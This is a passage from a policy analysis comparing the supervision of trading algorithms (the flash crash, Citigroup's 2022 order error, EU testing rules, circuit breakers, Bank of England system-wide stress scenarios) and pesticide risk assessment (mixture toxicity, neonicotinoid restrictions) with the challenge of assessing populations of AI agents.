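Citigroup's mistake is harder to separate from the market's response. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered the amount in the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order,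 and the rest went to an algorithm to be sold gradually over the day. The trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries.

A limit on the total value of an order would have stopped the mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had none. An assessor could have found this gap by entering an absurdly large order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority adds that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not test how orders flowed from one to the next. Citigroup owned all the linked systems, just as a configuration of agents has one owner, so it could have run that test by itself.

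The monitoring failed too. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. While the order was still running, Citigroup's staff asked colleagues and checked newswires to find out why prices were falling.

An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Banking Dive reports that Stockholm's main index fell nearly 8%. Both regulators say only that the sales coincided with falls in several European indices. They were judging Citigroup's controls, not other traders' behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the Swedish fall came from others selling or withdrawing. The British holiday may also have thinned trading. Better controls at Citigroup would have prevented the sale, but its effect on prices also depended on who was there to buy.

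### How long the answers took

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The delay is understandable given the amount of data. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the preliminary work alone covered more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities, on each exchange and for each millisecond of the day. The accusation against Sarao came five years after the crash, and Menkveld and Yueshen's article nine years after.

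In the Knight and Citigroup cases, the firm's own records were enough to identify the initial mistake. The SEC still took 14 months to publish its findings on Knight, and British regulators took two years to publish theirs on Citigroup.

The 2010 crash still has no agreed cause. When the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Later research mostly supports this, though a price limit on Waddell & Reed's algorithm might alone have prevented the crash. Explaining why that algorithm did so much damage requires knowing how much other traders could hold, whether arbitrage was working and how many firms would pause together. Knight's failure can be explained without any of this information, and so can Citigroup's, except for the size of the fall.

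Investigators could not have distinguished these cases using price charts alone, because all three show a sudden move and at least a partial recovery. They needed records that tied trades to the firms behind them. The futures exchange had such records in 2010, but the open internet has no equivalent for AI agents.

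## How are trading algorithms supervised, singly and market-wide?

Financial supervisors have dealt with interacting algorithms for many years, and in the EU they do so in layers. The firm that uses a trading algorithm tests it. The exchange checks that the algorithm works with its systems, and can halt trading if prices move too fast. Central banks look for risks to the financial system as a whole. The EU's two main regulations on the subject rely on checks of each algorithm before it is used and live controls while it is trading. They do not require anyone to test rival firms' algorithms together.

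### What the firm tests

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to test each new or substantially updated algorithm away from live trading, and to have a person designated by senior management authorise its use, before deploying it. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does nothing unintended, keeps working in stressed markets and "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions".

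The firm must then set limits on what the algorithm can do, including how many securities it trades, how large its orders are and how many venues (exchanges or similar trading platforms) it uses. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that cancels all its unfilled orders at once, and it must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it.

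Every year the firm reviews its algorithms, controls and compliance. Its risk managers write a report, which its internal auditors check and its senior managers approve. As part of this review, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest numbers of messages and trades from the previous six months.

That test measures the capacity of the firm's systems, not the effect of its orders on anyone else. At double the volume, Waddell & Reed's algorithm from the flash crash would have tried to sell twice as fast, and it could have passed as long as the firm's computers kept up.

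The duty not to contribute to disorderly trading goes further, since whether trading becomes disorderly depends partly on other firms. But the firm has to test for this without its rivals' algorithms, so it can only replay past trading or simulate other traders based on guesses about how they behave. The regulation requires further tests when the firm's own system or its access to a venue changes substantially, but not when other firms change their algorithms. The yearly review is the only fixed occasion for the firm to notice that the rest of the market has changed.

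### What the venue checks

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have each member run a conformance test on the venue's facilities before deploying an algorithm. The test checks whether the algorithm can place and cancel orders, read the venue's data and handle events such as a lost data feed or a suspended security. It resembles the proposed compatibility tests for AI agents that share a protocol, and it has the same limitation.

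Members must also certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly trading, and explain how they tested them. For this testing, the venue must offer either a simulator that reproduces real trading as closely as possible, including disorderly conditions, or dummy securities to trade. Members do not have to use either. Venues can accept a member's declaration and are not obliged "to validate the adequacy of those means or the outcome of that testing".

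European trading law already has a certificate that covers interaction, but firms issue it themselves, based on tests they design and mark. Under stricter checks, a venue that approved its members' algorithms might share the blame when one failed, and members would have to reveal strategies they keep secret from competitors.

Venues have much more power once trading starts. They must monitor orders in real time, for each member and in total, and generate alerts within five seconds. They cap the number of orders each member can send per second, reject orders with extreme prices or sizes, and can suspend a member's access. By monitoring total orders, a venue can detect a surge that no member could see in its own records because each contributed only a little.

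In 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) proposed replacing this regulation with a version that has new rules on halting trading. In September 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the 2017 version as in force.

### How a circuit breaker works

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts or limits activity across a market when a set threshold is crossed. American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies late in the day. If the fall reaches 20%, they close for the rest of the day.

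European venues usually halt one security at a time. Many compare each potential trade with two reference prices. Suppose a share opened at €100, and its venue halts trading if the next trade would be more than 3% away from the last one or more than 10% away from the opening price. A sudden drop from €100 to €96 would breach the first limit. A series of 1% falls would breach only the second, once the price went below €90. The venue then typically holds an auction. It collects buy and sell orders for a few minutes, finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and restarts trading at that price.

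The halt interrupts feedback. An algorithm that sells because the price has just fallen has no new price to react to, and people get time to check whether the news is real and whether the shares have become cheap. The rule responds to the joint result of trading, whether one firm made a typing error or a hundred firms followed the same signal, so it can protect a market against some failures that nobody has predicted. However, a breaker acts only after prices have moved a long way.

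Circuit breakers can also cause trouble. In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed with a theoretical model that traders may place orders earlier when they fear a halt. Suppose a share is at €91 and trading stops at €90. Someone who needs cash today will sell now rather than risk being locked out, which pushes the price closer to €90 and gives the next seller more reason to hurry. This is called the *magnet effect*.

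In January 2016, a circuit breaker seemed to worsen the falls in China's stock market that it was meant to limit. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day of trading under the rule. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator dropped the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, later presented a model in which a breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as the limit approaches, so the market reaches the limit more often.

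The Chinese limits were unusually close together, however, and investors already had reasons to sell. American exchanges halted all share trading four times in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. That review was not independent, because the exchanges that run the breakers took part in it. Still, the two cases suggest that the size and spacing of the limits matter a great deal. EU venues can also weaken the magnet effect by keeping the exact limits secret, which the 2017 regulation allows.

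A halt can also disturb markets that stay open. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because arbitrageurs could not price or trade the paused shares. Each pause followed its rule, but together they weakened the arbitrage that normally keeps prices in line. A supervisor who adds a circuit breaker for each security or platform has to consider how the breakers interact, just as with the algorithms.

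### Uneven testing, and what ESMA advises on AI

The rules took effect in January 2018, but firms and national supervisors still interpret them differently. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that the scope, frequency and intensity of testing vary significantly across the industry. Some variation is reasonable, since a complex algorithm needs more tests than a simple one. But firms also disagree on what counts as one trading strategy. Some treat their trading in many securities and venues as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. This makes it hard for supervisors to compare firms or to identify which strategy was responsible when trading becomes disorderly.

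ESMA now defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective and produces observable trading behaviour. The dispute over what to count has lasted eight years in an industry with licensed firms and detailed records, and regulators of AI agents could expect the same.

The briefing also follows up on the Nordic crash of 2022, which began with Citigroup's mistaken order. In 2024, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed the controls that firms apply to orders before they reach the market. They found that most firms had such controls, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA's advice addresses two of Citigroup's failures. A warning that traders can override does not count as a real block. When an algorithm splits a large order, the firm has to apply its limits to the original order as well as to the pieces, because each piece may look harmless.

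According to the briefing, the AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as high-risk. The trading rules do not mention AI but still apply to it. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which will be difficult for firms that rely on large language models.

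ESMA points out that some firms use AI to generate trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders. Two firms with different trading algorithms could still buy and sell together if both take their signals from the same model. Testing the two algorithms would not reveal this connection, so a supervisor would have to ask where the signals came from.

The briefing deals with this firm by firm. It advises each firm to take account of AI signals when setting its own limits, and its testing guidance covers each firm's own algorithms. National supervisors do not have to follow it, since ESMA (2026) describes the document as a "nonbinding convergence tool".

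### Why firm-by-firm supervision was not enough

*Microprudential supervision* concerns the soundness of each firm, and *macroprudential supervision* concerns the stability of the whole financial system. Governments greatly expanded macroprudential supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. Before then, supervisors mostly assumed that if each bank was sound, the system would be too. But many banks held similar assets and relied on similar short-term loans, and measures that protected one bank could hurt the others.

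Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets, funded by £5 billion of its own capital and £95 billion of debt. Its supervisor requires capital of at least 5% of assets. The bank loses £1 billion, leaving it with £4 billion of capital and £99 billion of assets. To get back to 5%, it sells £19 billion of assets and uses the money to repay debt. If every £100 billion of sales lowers the price of these assets by 1%, the sale lowers it by 0.19%, and the bank loses another £0.15 billion on its remaining £80 billion. It then has to sell a further £2.9 billion, and the next round is smaller still.

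Now suppose that ten identical banks suffer the same loss and respond in the same way. Together they sell £190 billion, which lowers the price by 1.9%. Each bank loses another £1.5 billion and has to sell £28.9 billion more, compared with £19 billion the first time. The sales grow because each bank is doing what its supervisor requires.

| | One bank suffers the loss | Ten banks suffer the loss |
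|---|---|---|
| First sale by each bank | £19 billion | £19 billion |
| Resulting fall in price | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| Capital left at each bank | £3.85 billion | £2.48 billion |
| Second sale by each bank | £2.9 billion | £28.9 billion |

A microprudential supervisor examining any one of these banks would see the same balance sheet and the same sensible plan in both cases, while a macroprudential supervisor would ask how many other banks have that plan. As with Germany's solar inverters, the remedy may still be a requirement for each bank. If all the banks had started with £7 billion of capital, the first loss would have left them above the minimum, and none would have had to sell.

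In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which Parliament put on a legal footing in 2012, oversees the stability of the financial system as a whole. It can make banks build up extra capital in good times to use in bad ones, and by law it must publish a report on the system's stability twice a year (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026). It has fewer direct powers over investment funds, hedge funds and insurers, which now account for much of the trading in important markets.

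### The Bank of England's system-wide scenario

Those other firms caused an emergency in September 2022. The price of British government bonds fell sharply, and pension funds that had invested with borrowed money had to find cash quickly. They sold bonds, which lowered prices further and forced more sales, until the Bank of England began buying. In June 2023, the Bank launched its *system-wide exploratory scenario* to find out how the whole market would respond to another shock.

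About 50 institutions took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, asset managers and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. The Bank gave them all the same imaginary crisis, a ten-day shock to world markets that was faster, broader and longer-lasting than recent ones. In the first round, each institution worked out its losses and its need for cash, then reported what it would sell, whom it would ask for loans and how it would respond to such requests from others. The Bank combined and compared the answers. In the second round, it told the participants how their combined actions had changed conditions and asked what they would do now.

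The Bank published its results in November 2024. Many funds had planned to raise cash through *repo*, which means selling a bond and agreeing to buy it back later, in effect borrowing against it. The banks were not willing to lend as much as the funds expected. Each fund's plan could look reasonable to its own supervisor. For example, if five funds each count on borrowing £2 billion from a bank that will lend £6 billion in total, any one of them can carry out its plan, but together they are £4 billion short.

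Participants' answers also conflicted in the market for British companies' bonds, where many intended to sell and few intended to buy. The Bank concluded that this market would come close to seizing up. The government bond market held up better, partly because pension funds had kept larger reserves since 2022. Combining the answers therefore showed the system's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

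The exercise had no pass mark, and the Bank did not use it to judge individual institutions, which probably made it easier for participants to be frank. But they were describing what they thought they would do, with plenty of time to think, and they might behave differently in a panic. The exercise took about a year and a half. It suits decisions that people make over several days, such as whether to renew a loan, much better than those that software makes in milliseconds.

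### What central bankers expect from AI agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wants to apply to AI agents the Bank's method of running exercises that study how firms "behave as they learn of each other's actions". Her June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), argues that AI makes these exercises more important. If agents respond in the same way to the same trigger, they could make a stressed market more volatile. Breeden therefore thinks supervisors need to ask whether the system can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

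The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was already planning tests focused on herding that could amplify a sell-off. The Bank is working on simulation methods with Germany's central bank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. In one of these projects, Project Logos, they place agents based on language models in a simulated financial market and observe what the agents do. They aim to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, but Breeden reported no results.

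If herding comes from something in the individual agent, such as its instructions, an assessor could look for it when certifying each agent, but individual checks would miss a cause that lies in the mixture of agents in the market. The Federal Reserve and European Central Bank experiments with artificial investors do not settle which of these causes herding.

Breeden raised three possible safeguards for further study: making markets more resilient, giving trading agents objectives that reflect the public interest, and creating market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further and called for such a switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). He also wanted rigorous testing of the most advanced models (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*).

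A kill switch that halts all trading in a market works like an ordinary circuit breaker, but one that shuts down a single faulty model while the market stays open removes every trading agent that depends on that model at once. Some of those agents may have been offering to buy, so shutting down a popular model could cause a mass withdrawal like the one in the flash crash. A supervisor would need to know how much of the market ran on the model before using the switch.

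Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech in November on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr warned that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data might react similarly to news, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt whole markets. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Barr was also concerned about self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets.

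These are warnings about what could happen. Barr said that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, and Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for less risky work such as research. The Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

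Barr's other example may be harder to supervise. Customers could let agents move their savings automatically to whichever bank pays more interest or looks safer. If many agents reacted to the same sign of trouble, they could empty a bank before its managers or regulators had time to respond, even though each agent would be serving its owner well. The EU's trading rules would not help, because these agents do not trade on a venue. Some large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts, with no way to verify that the customers had authorised them.

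### How far the comparison with markets goes

Trading supervisors have advantages that supervisors of other AI agents mostly lack. Trading passes through a limited number of venues, the venues know their members, everyone can see the price, and regulators can obtain the records. A platform that admits agents from many companies could reproduce some of these conditions, but the open internet has almost none.

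| | Trading on an exchange | Agents on one company's platform | Agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where interactions can be observed | A limited number of venues | The platform | No common point |
| Who is taking part | The venue knows its members, and each firm must be able to trace its orders | The operator can require registration | Often unknown |
| What to measure | Price and volume | Sometimes a price, otherwise whatever the operator chooses | No common measure |
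| Who holds the data | Venues and financial regulators | The operator | Many separate companies |

The lack of a venue is probably the most serious difference, because it leaves no place to apply a limit. An exchange can reject an order regardless of why an algorithm sent it, but two agents that negotiate by email have no exchange between them. The deposit agents are easier to limit because every transfer still goes through a bank and a payment system, and either could delay it.

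EU law makes a firm responsible for every trading order. Firms are responsible for the algorithms they buy, and brokers that let clients trade through their systems are responsible for those clients' orders. A supervisor can therefore trace a harmful pattern to particular firms and require them to change. On a network like Moltbook, which has many agents and few identifiable owners, a supervisor might find nobody it can require to act.

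A market's circuit breaker can measure price, and a fall of 7% in ten minutes is alarming whatever the cause. The right measure is much less obvious when agents book job interviews or hospital appointments. In the example of the two hospitals that shared a booking agent, the number of completed interviews would have looked healthy and would not have revealed the discrimination. To detect it, an operator would have had to choose the right measure before knowing what would go wrong.

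Stopping a market also does less harm than stopping most other things. Exchanges close every night, and an investor who can't sell for 15 minutes usually still has the shares. A patient whose agent stops halfway through arranging urgent treatment may be worse off than if the faulty system had kept running. A circuit breaker for agents outside finance might have to slow them down or hand their work to people, and enough people would have to be available to take over.

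Markets did not start out with all these advantages. In 2010, American regulators had no single record of all orders, and they did not require the industry to build one until 2012. Legislators could create some of the missing conditions for AI agents, particularly on platforms that already control who can join. But even with licensed firms, good records and a visible price, the EU has not tried to certify a market's algorithms as a population. It lets firms vouch for their own algorithms and gives venues the power to stop trading when that is not enough.

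## How does ecological risk assessment deal with effects at scale?

Ecological risk assessment estimates how likely a disturbance, such as a chemical, a dam or an introduced species, is to harm wildlife. Regulators use it to decide, for example, whether a company may sell a pesticide. They approve pesticides one at a time, but farmers spray many products across the same landscape. Pesticide regulators also lack most of the advantages of financial supervisors. They have no central exchange where they can watch or stop the spraying, and no market price that falls when insects start to disappear.

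### The three phases

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described its method in *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998). In *problem formulation*, assessors and the officials who will use the results agree on what to protect, and the assessors write down how harm might occur. In *analysis*, they estimate how much of a chemical animals will encounter and what each amount does to them. In *risk characterisation*, they combine the two estimates and state how confident they are.

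The guidelines illustrate this with carbofuran, an insecticide that farmers applied as granules. EPA wanted to protect birds that feed on farmland and suspected that eating the granules killed them. Assessors estimated how many granules lay on each square foot of soil. They knew from laboratory tests how many granules made up a dose that kills half the birds that swallow it. They divided the first number by the second to get the number of such doses per square foot.

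A ratio like this can separate high risks from low ones, but it can't predict how many birds will die. EPA warns that cutting a ratio from 25 to 12 has no clear meaning for wildlife. Officials also had reports of more than 40 incidents in which carbofuran had killed birds of nearly 30 species. Some of the field studies had serious flaws, such as no untreated sites for comparison, but the studies agreed with the laboratory results, and EPA concluded that the risk was high.

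### What regulators protect and what they measure

EPA separates the *assessment endpoint*, which the regulator wants to protect, from the *measure of effect*, which someone measures. An assessment endpoint must name a thing and a characteristic of it, such as the breeding success of coho salmon. EPA considers "ecological integrity" too vague to use.

Sometimes assessors can measure the very thing they want to protect. For the breeding success of blue jays, they can count eggs and fledglings. But nobody should poison an endangered seed-eating bird to find out how sensitive it is, so assessors test a similar species. That species should also eat seeds, because an insect-eating bird might be just as sensitive to a pesticide on seeds but wouldn't show how much of it the endangered bird swallows.

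Regulators want to protect bee populations, but a basic laboratory test counts how many adult honeybees die within a few days of a dose. To predict effects on populations from that result, an assessor has to estimate the dose bees receive in the field, whether other species are equally sensitive, whether the survivors can still find their way home, and whether colonies can replace the dead. An error in any of these estimates can make the test misleading. Schriever, Jene and colleagues (2025), in *The European regulatory system for plant protection products*, acknowledge that the water flea *Daphnia magna*, the usual test species for aquatic invertebrates, is insensitive to an important group of insecticides, the neonicotinoids. They add that for about 20 years the EU has required insecticide tests on additional species, such as midge larvae.

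### From the laboratory to the field

Assessors usually begin with cheap tests and pessimistic assumptions. Suppose an insecticide disables half the water fleas in a laboratory test at 100 micrograms per litre. The assessor divides that concentration by a safety factor of, say, 100, to allow for more sensitive species and for the differences between a laboratory and a stream. If the expected concentration in streams is below the resulting limit of 1 microgram per litre, the product passes. Otherwise, the maker can pay for more realistic tests, first with more species, then in artificial ponds or in fields. The safety factor generally shrinks as the evidence improves.

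This saves money and animals, but it relies on the first tier being conservative enough, because a product that wrongly passes never reaches the field tests that might have revealed the mistake. Schriever and colleagues, most of whom work for the pesticide makers BASF, Syngenta and Bayer, defend the system by citing comparisons of laboratory results with earthworm field studies and artificial pond experiments. In both cases, the standard tests with their safety factors were protective enough.

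EPA notes that researchers often cannot repeat field tests, and that a survey may find no harm because it was too insensitive to detect any. Even a good field test normally covers a single product. Moore, McCarroll-Butler and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Protective to the Environment is the Pesticide Risk Assessment* that a US application to register a pesticide typically includes more than 100 studies. Another 100 studies of the same product would not show its effects in combination with a farmer's other chemicals.

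### Ten doses that look harmless

Toxicologists have two simple rules for predicting the effect of a mixture. *Concentration addition* treats the substances as if they were dilutions of one another. Let EC50 be the concentration of a substance that affects half the animals, and *C* the concentration actually present. According to the formula in *Mixture toxicity of six pharmaceuticals*, the mixture affects half the animals when

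*C*₁/EC50₁ + *C*₂/EC50₂ + … = 1.

When ten substances are each present at a tenth of their own EC50 (the concentration that affects half the animals), the fractions add up to 1, so together the substances affect half the animals. Each substance alone might affect only 1%, and a test on 20 animals would then usually find no effect.

*Independent action* treats the substances as separate dangers, so an animal escapes harm only if it escapes every one. If each of ten substances affects 1% of animals, about 90% of animals (0.99¹⁰) escape all ten, and the mixture affects about 10%.

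*Assessing Combined Effects for Mixtures of Similar and Dissimilar Acting Neuroactive Substances* gives the usual guidance, which is to use concentration addition for substances that work in the same way, such as insecticides that block the same enzyme, and independent action for substances that work in different ways. Concentration addition often predicts more harm. But if the effect rises only slowly with the dose, a tenth of the EC50 may already affect 9% of animals, and independent action then predicts more.

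| How the effect rises with dose | Each substance alone | Ten together, concentration addition | Ten together, independent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeply | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Slowly | 9% | 50% | 61% |

*Additivity and Interactions in Ecotoxicity of Pollutant Mixtures* reviews a series of experiments, starting in 1999, that tested how well the rules work. Each rule predicted its own kind of mixture fairly well, and doses too small to have a detectable effect alone still contributed to the total effect. Neither rule allows for substances that change one another's effects. For example, some fungicides slow the enzymes that bees use to break down certain insecticides, which makes those insecticides more poisonous to the bees. *Risk Assessment of Combined Exposure to Multiple Chemicals* explains that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, assumes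 concentration addition unless evidence supports a different assumption.

The loads that agents place on a shared resource add up in the first way. If a clinic's booking system fails at 1,000 requests a minute, ten agents sending 100 each will make it fail, no matter who built them. Unrelated mistakes by different agents combine in the second way. The effects of agents that respond to one another, like the retailers' agents that kept raising their orders, follow neither rule.

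### How the EU came to restrict neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids spread through a plant's tissues, so a coating on the seed protects the growing crop. Small amounts also reach the pollen and nectar. The EU approved the three most important neonicotinoids, clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid, in the second half of the 2000s, after some had been used in individual countries for years.

In 2008, insecticide dust from badly coated maize seed poisoned thousands of honeybee colonies in south-west Germany. Better individual tests could have caught the defects in the product and the sowing machines. Later studies found harm from doses that did not kill bees outright. In 2012, Whitehorn and colleagues fed bumblebee colonies imidacloprid at levels like those in treated crops and then put them in the field, where they produced 85% fewer new queens than untreated colonies. Henry and colleagues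 found that honeybees given a non-lethal dose of thiamethoxam were more likely to get lost on the way home. A test that counted deaths over two days would have missed both effects. In January 2013, EFSA identified high risks from several uses of imidacloprid, thiamethoxam and clothianidin, and that year the EU banned all three on crops that attract bees, with some exceptions.

Field experiments then shifted regulators' concern toward wild bees. In 2015, Rundlöf and colleagues compared eight Swedish rapeseed fields grown from coated seed with eight grown from uncoated seed. Near the treated fields, wild bees were scarcer, solitary bees failed to nest and bumblebee colonies grew less, but honeybee colonies showed no significant effect. Most testing had relied on honeybees, whose response did not predict the harm to wild bees. A larger trial by Woodcock and colleagues in 2017, paid for mainly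 by Bayer and Syngenta, found harm to honeybees in Hungary and Britain but not in Germany, so the effect of the same product depended on where farmers used it. In 2018 EFSA concluded that most outdoor uses posed a risk to bees, and the EU banned all use outside greenhouses.

This was only partly a failure of individual assessment. EFSA reached its conclusions by reassessing each substance and each use, with better measurements of what matters to bees. It didn't have to assess all the insecticides in a landscape together. The EU also never limited the total amount of these substances farmers could use, even though the amount spread over the British countryside roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2014.

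### Approving products one by one

That last figure comes from *Toward pesticidovigilance* (Milner and Boyd, 2017), published when Boyd was chief scientific adviser to Britain's environment ministry. They argue that market demand determines the total dose because nobody has worked out how much pesticide a landscape can tolerate. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects for as long as a medicine is on sale. Pesticide regulators have no equivalent for normal use, even though an EU licence typically lasts 10 to 15 years. Milner and Boyd say it is false to assume that a chemical that passed its tests is harmless at industrial scale.

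Topping, Aldrich and Berny (2020), in *Overhaul environmental risk assessment for pesticides*, add that the assessment rests on assumptions about farmland that may no longer hold. Topping reports in ScienceNordic's *Biodiversity at risk because we don't assess the risk of pesticides properly* that Italian apple growers used about 41 active substances on average, in about 26 applications. Suppose all 41 were present at once and worked in the same way, each at a hundredth of its EC50. Under concentration addition, they would reach 0.41 of the dose that affects half the animals. On the steeper of the two curves above, that would affect about 14% of them, compared with 0.01% for one substance alone. This exaggerates the danger, because the substances break down and don't all work in the same way. It still shows that a safety factor of 100 leaves room for a few products but not an unlimited number.

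In Topping's other example, regulators accept that an insecticide will kill some harmless insects in the field, provided their numbers soon recover. Researchers usually test recovery on a small sprayed plot, which insects recolonise from the unsprayed land around it. On a modern farm, the sprayed land surrounds small patches of unsprayed land, so there may be few insects left to return. Similarly, a trading firm's pause in the flash crash was safe only while other firms kept buying.

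Topping proposes replacing the yes-or-no decision with an allowable volume for each group of pesticides in each landscape, and regulators would adjust that volume as monitoring results came in. Europe's grid operators similarly capped the total generation that could switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz.

How much damage the present system allows is harder to establish. In Popular Science's *Pesticide testing is flawed*, Topping says that scientists cannot directly link the decline in biodiversity to pesticides. Schriever and colleagues blame changes in land use more than pesticides. They cite a stream in a German nature reserve, away from farming, where insects declined by over 80% in 42 years. They also note that two teams drew different conclusions from the same survey of German streams. One team blamed mainly pesticides. The other studied some of the sites and found that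 chemicals washed off streets dominated in its laboratory tests.

In the industry's reply to this criticism, Schriever and colleagues point out that national authorities do assess the combined effect of the substances within one product, but accept that mixture assessments leave out series of sprayings and whole landscapes. They also found that measured concentrations only occasionally exceeded the predicted ones. This is good evidence that the exposure models work for single substances, but it doesn't establish what the substances do together.

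Officials have moved closer to the critics. Duquesne, Aldrich and colleagues, who include staff of EFSA and of German, Swiss, Swedish and French agencies, accept in *Advancing environmental risk assessment (ERA) of plant protection products* that current practice does not protect the environment sufficiently. Their article is not an official reply, and Annette Aldrich of the Swiss environment office also co-wrote the 2020 critique. Topping, Aldrich and EFSA staff have since worked on a framework for assessing whole landscapes, which Fernandez-Agudo, Aldrich and colleagues describe in *Problem formulation and conceptual framework for landscape-based environmental risk assessment of pesticides*.

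Duquesne and colleagues would use detailed landscape models to find out what drives the risk, and derive simpler tools from them for routine use. They do not want a detailed model in every application, because each extra parameter gives the applicant and the regulator something else to argue about and can delay the decision. The same approach could work for AI agents. A regulator could run a few demanding simulations of a population and turn the results into limits that an assessor can check on one agent.

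So far the change is mostly in research. At the end of 2025 the EU still assessed pesticides substance by substance. The Commission had proposed binding targets to halve the use and risk of chemical pesticides by 2030, the closest the EU came to a limit on total use, but it withdrew the proposal in 2024.

### Looking for harm that nobody predicted

Under EU Directive 2001/18/EC, a company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop must plan two kinds of post-approval monitoring. *Case-specific monitoring* checks whether the risk assessment was right about a particular danger. *General surveillance* looks for harm that the assessment did not foresee.

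Both apply to MON 810, a maize grown in the EU, mainly in Spain, that produces a protein toxic to the corn borer, a moth larva. The predicted danger was that corn borers would become resistant, which depends on how much of the maize a whole region grows. Farmers with more than five hectares of it therefore have to plant at least 20% ordinary maize, where susceptible insects survive and can breed with resistant ones. The company tests insects from the growing areas for signs of resistance. Like the rule for German solar inverters, the planting rule applies to each farmer but is based on their combined effect.

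For general surveillance, the company has relied heavily on a yearly questionnaire to about 250 farmers. EFSA has found no sign of unexpected harm in the results, but has repeatedly criticised the methods. If a problem affected one farm in 1,000, a random sample of 250 farms would have a 78% chance of including none of the affected farms. Without a prediction to test, it is also unclear what the surveillance should count.

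Providers could divide their post-market monitoring under the AI Act in the same way. They would know what to look for with a known danger, such as many agents withdrawing on the same trigger, but general surveillance would be harder. Companies that sell modified crops can use bird counts and insect surveys that others already run, whereas few independent bodies collect comparable data on what agents do.

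### When a population makes up for its losses

Individual tests can also exaggerate harm. Suppose 1,000 fish hatch in a pond that has food and shelter for only 100, so the other 900 normally die. A laboratory test would record 50% mortality for a chemical that kills half of the hatchlings, but in the pond the remaining 500 would compete for the same 100 places, and the adult population would stay the same. Ecologists call this *compensation*. It can hide growing damage until fewer than 100 hatchlings survive. If the chemical kills 95%, only 50 remain and the adult population falls by half.

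How much harm a population can withstand depends on the species. EPA notes that a 10% fall in reproduction may matter more for slow-growing trees than for algae that multiply quickly. The ability to replace losses may also help explain the Swedish results. A honeybee colony has tens of thousands of workers and can replace many of those it loses, but a solitary bee raises her young alone, so they may die if she does.

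For the same reason, some agent failures matter less than individual tests suggest. If a booking agent fails on 5% of requests and each failed request goes to a second agent that also fails 5% of the time, only 0.25% of requests fail twice. An assessor who rejected the first agent for its 5% failure rate might do more harm than good. The 0.25% figure assumes that the two agents fail independently, which they may not if they share a model.

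### Agents, chemicals and invasive species

Researchers compared artificial systems with ecosystems before today's AI agents existed. In 2011, Haldane and May argued that diversifying could make each bank safer but the financial system more fragile, because the banks would end up holding the same assets. In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying machines as biologists study animals, both individually and in groups. Neither paper applies EPA's procedure to the approval of AI agents.

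The comparison is most useful for harms that accumulate. Regulators of both pesticides and agents need to know how much of a product people use as well as what one unit does. Ecological risk assessors also name what they want to protect before choosing a test, and regulators of agents can do the same.

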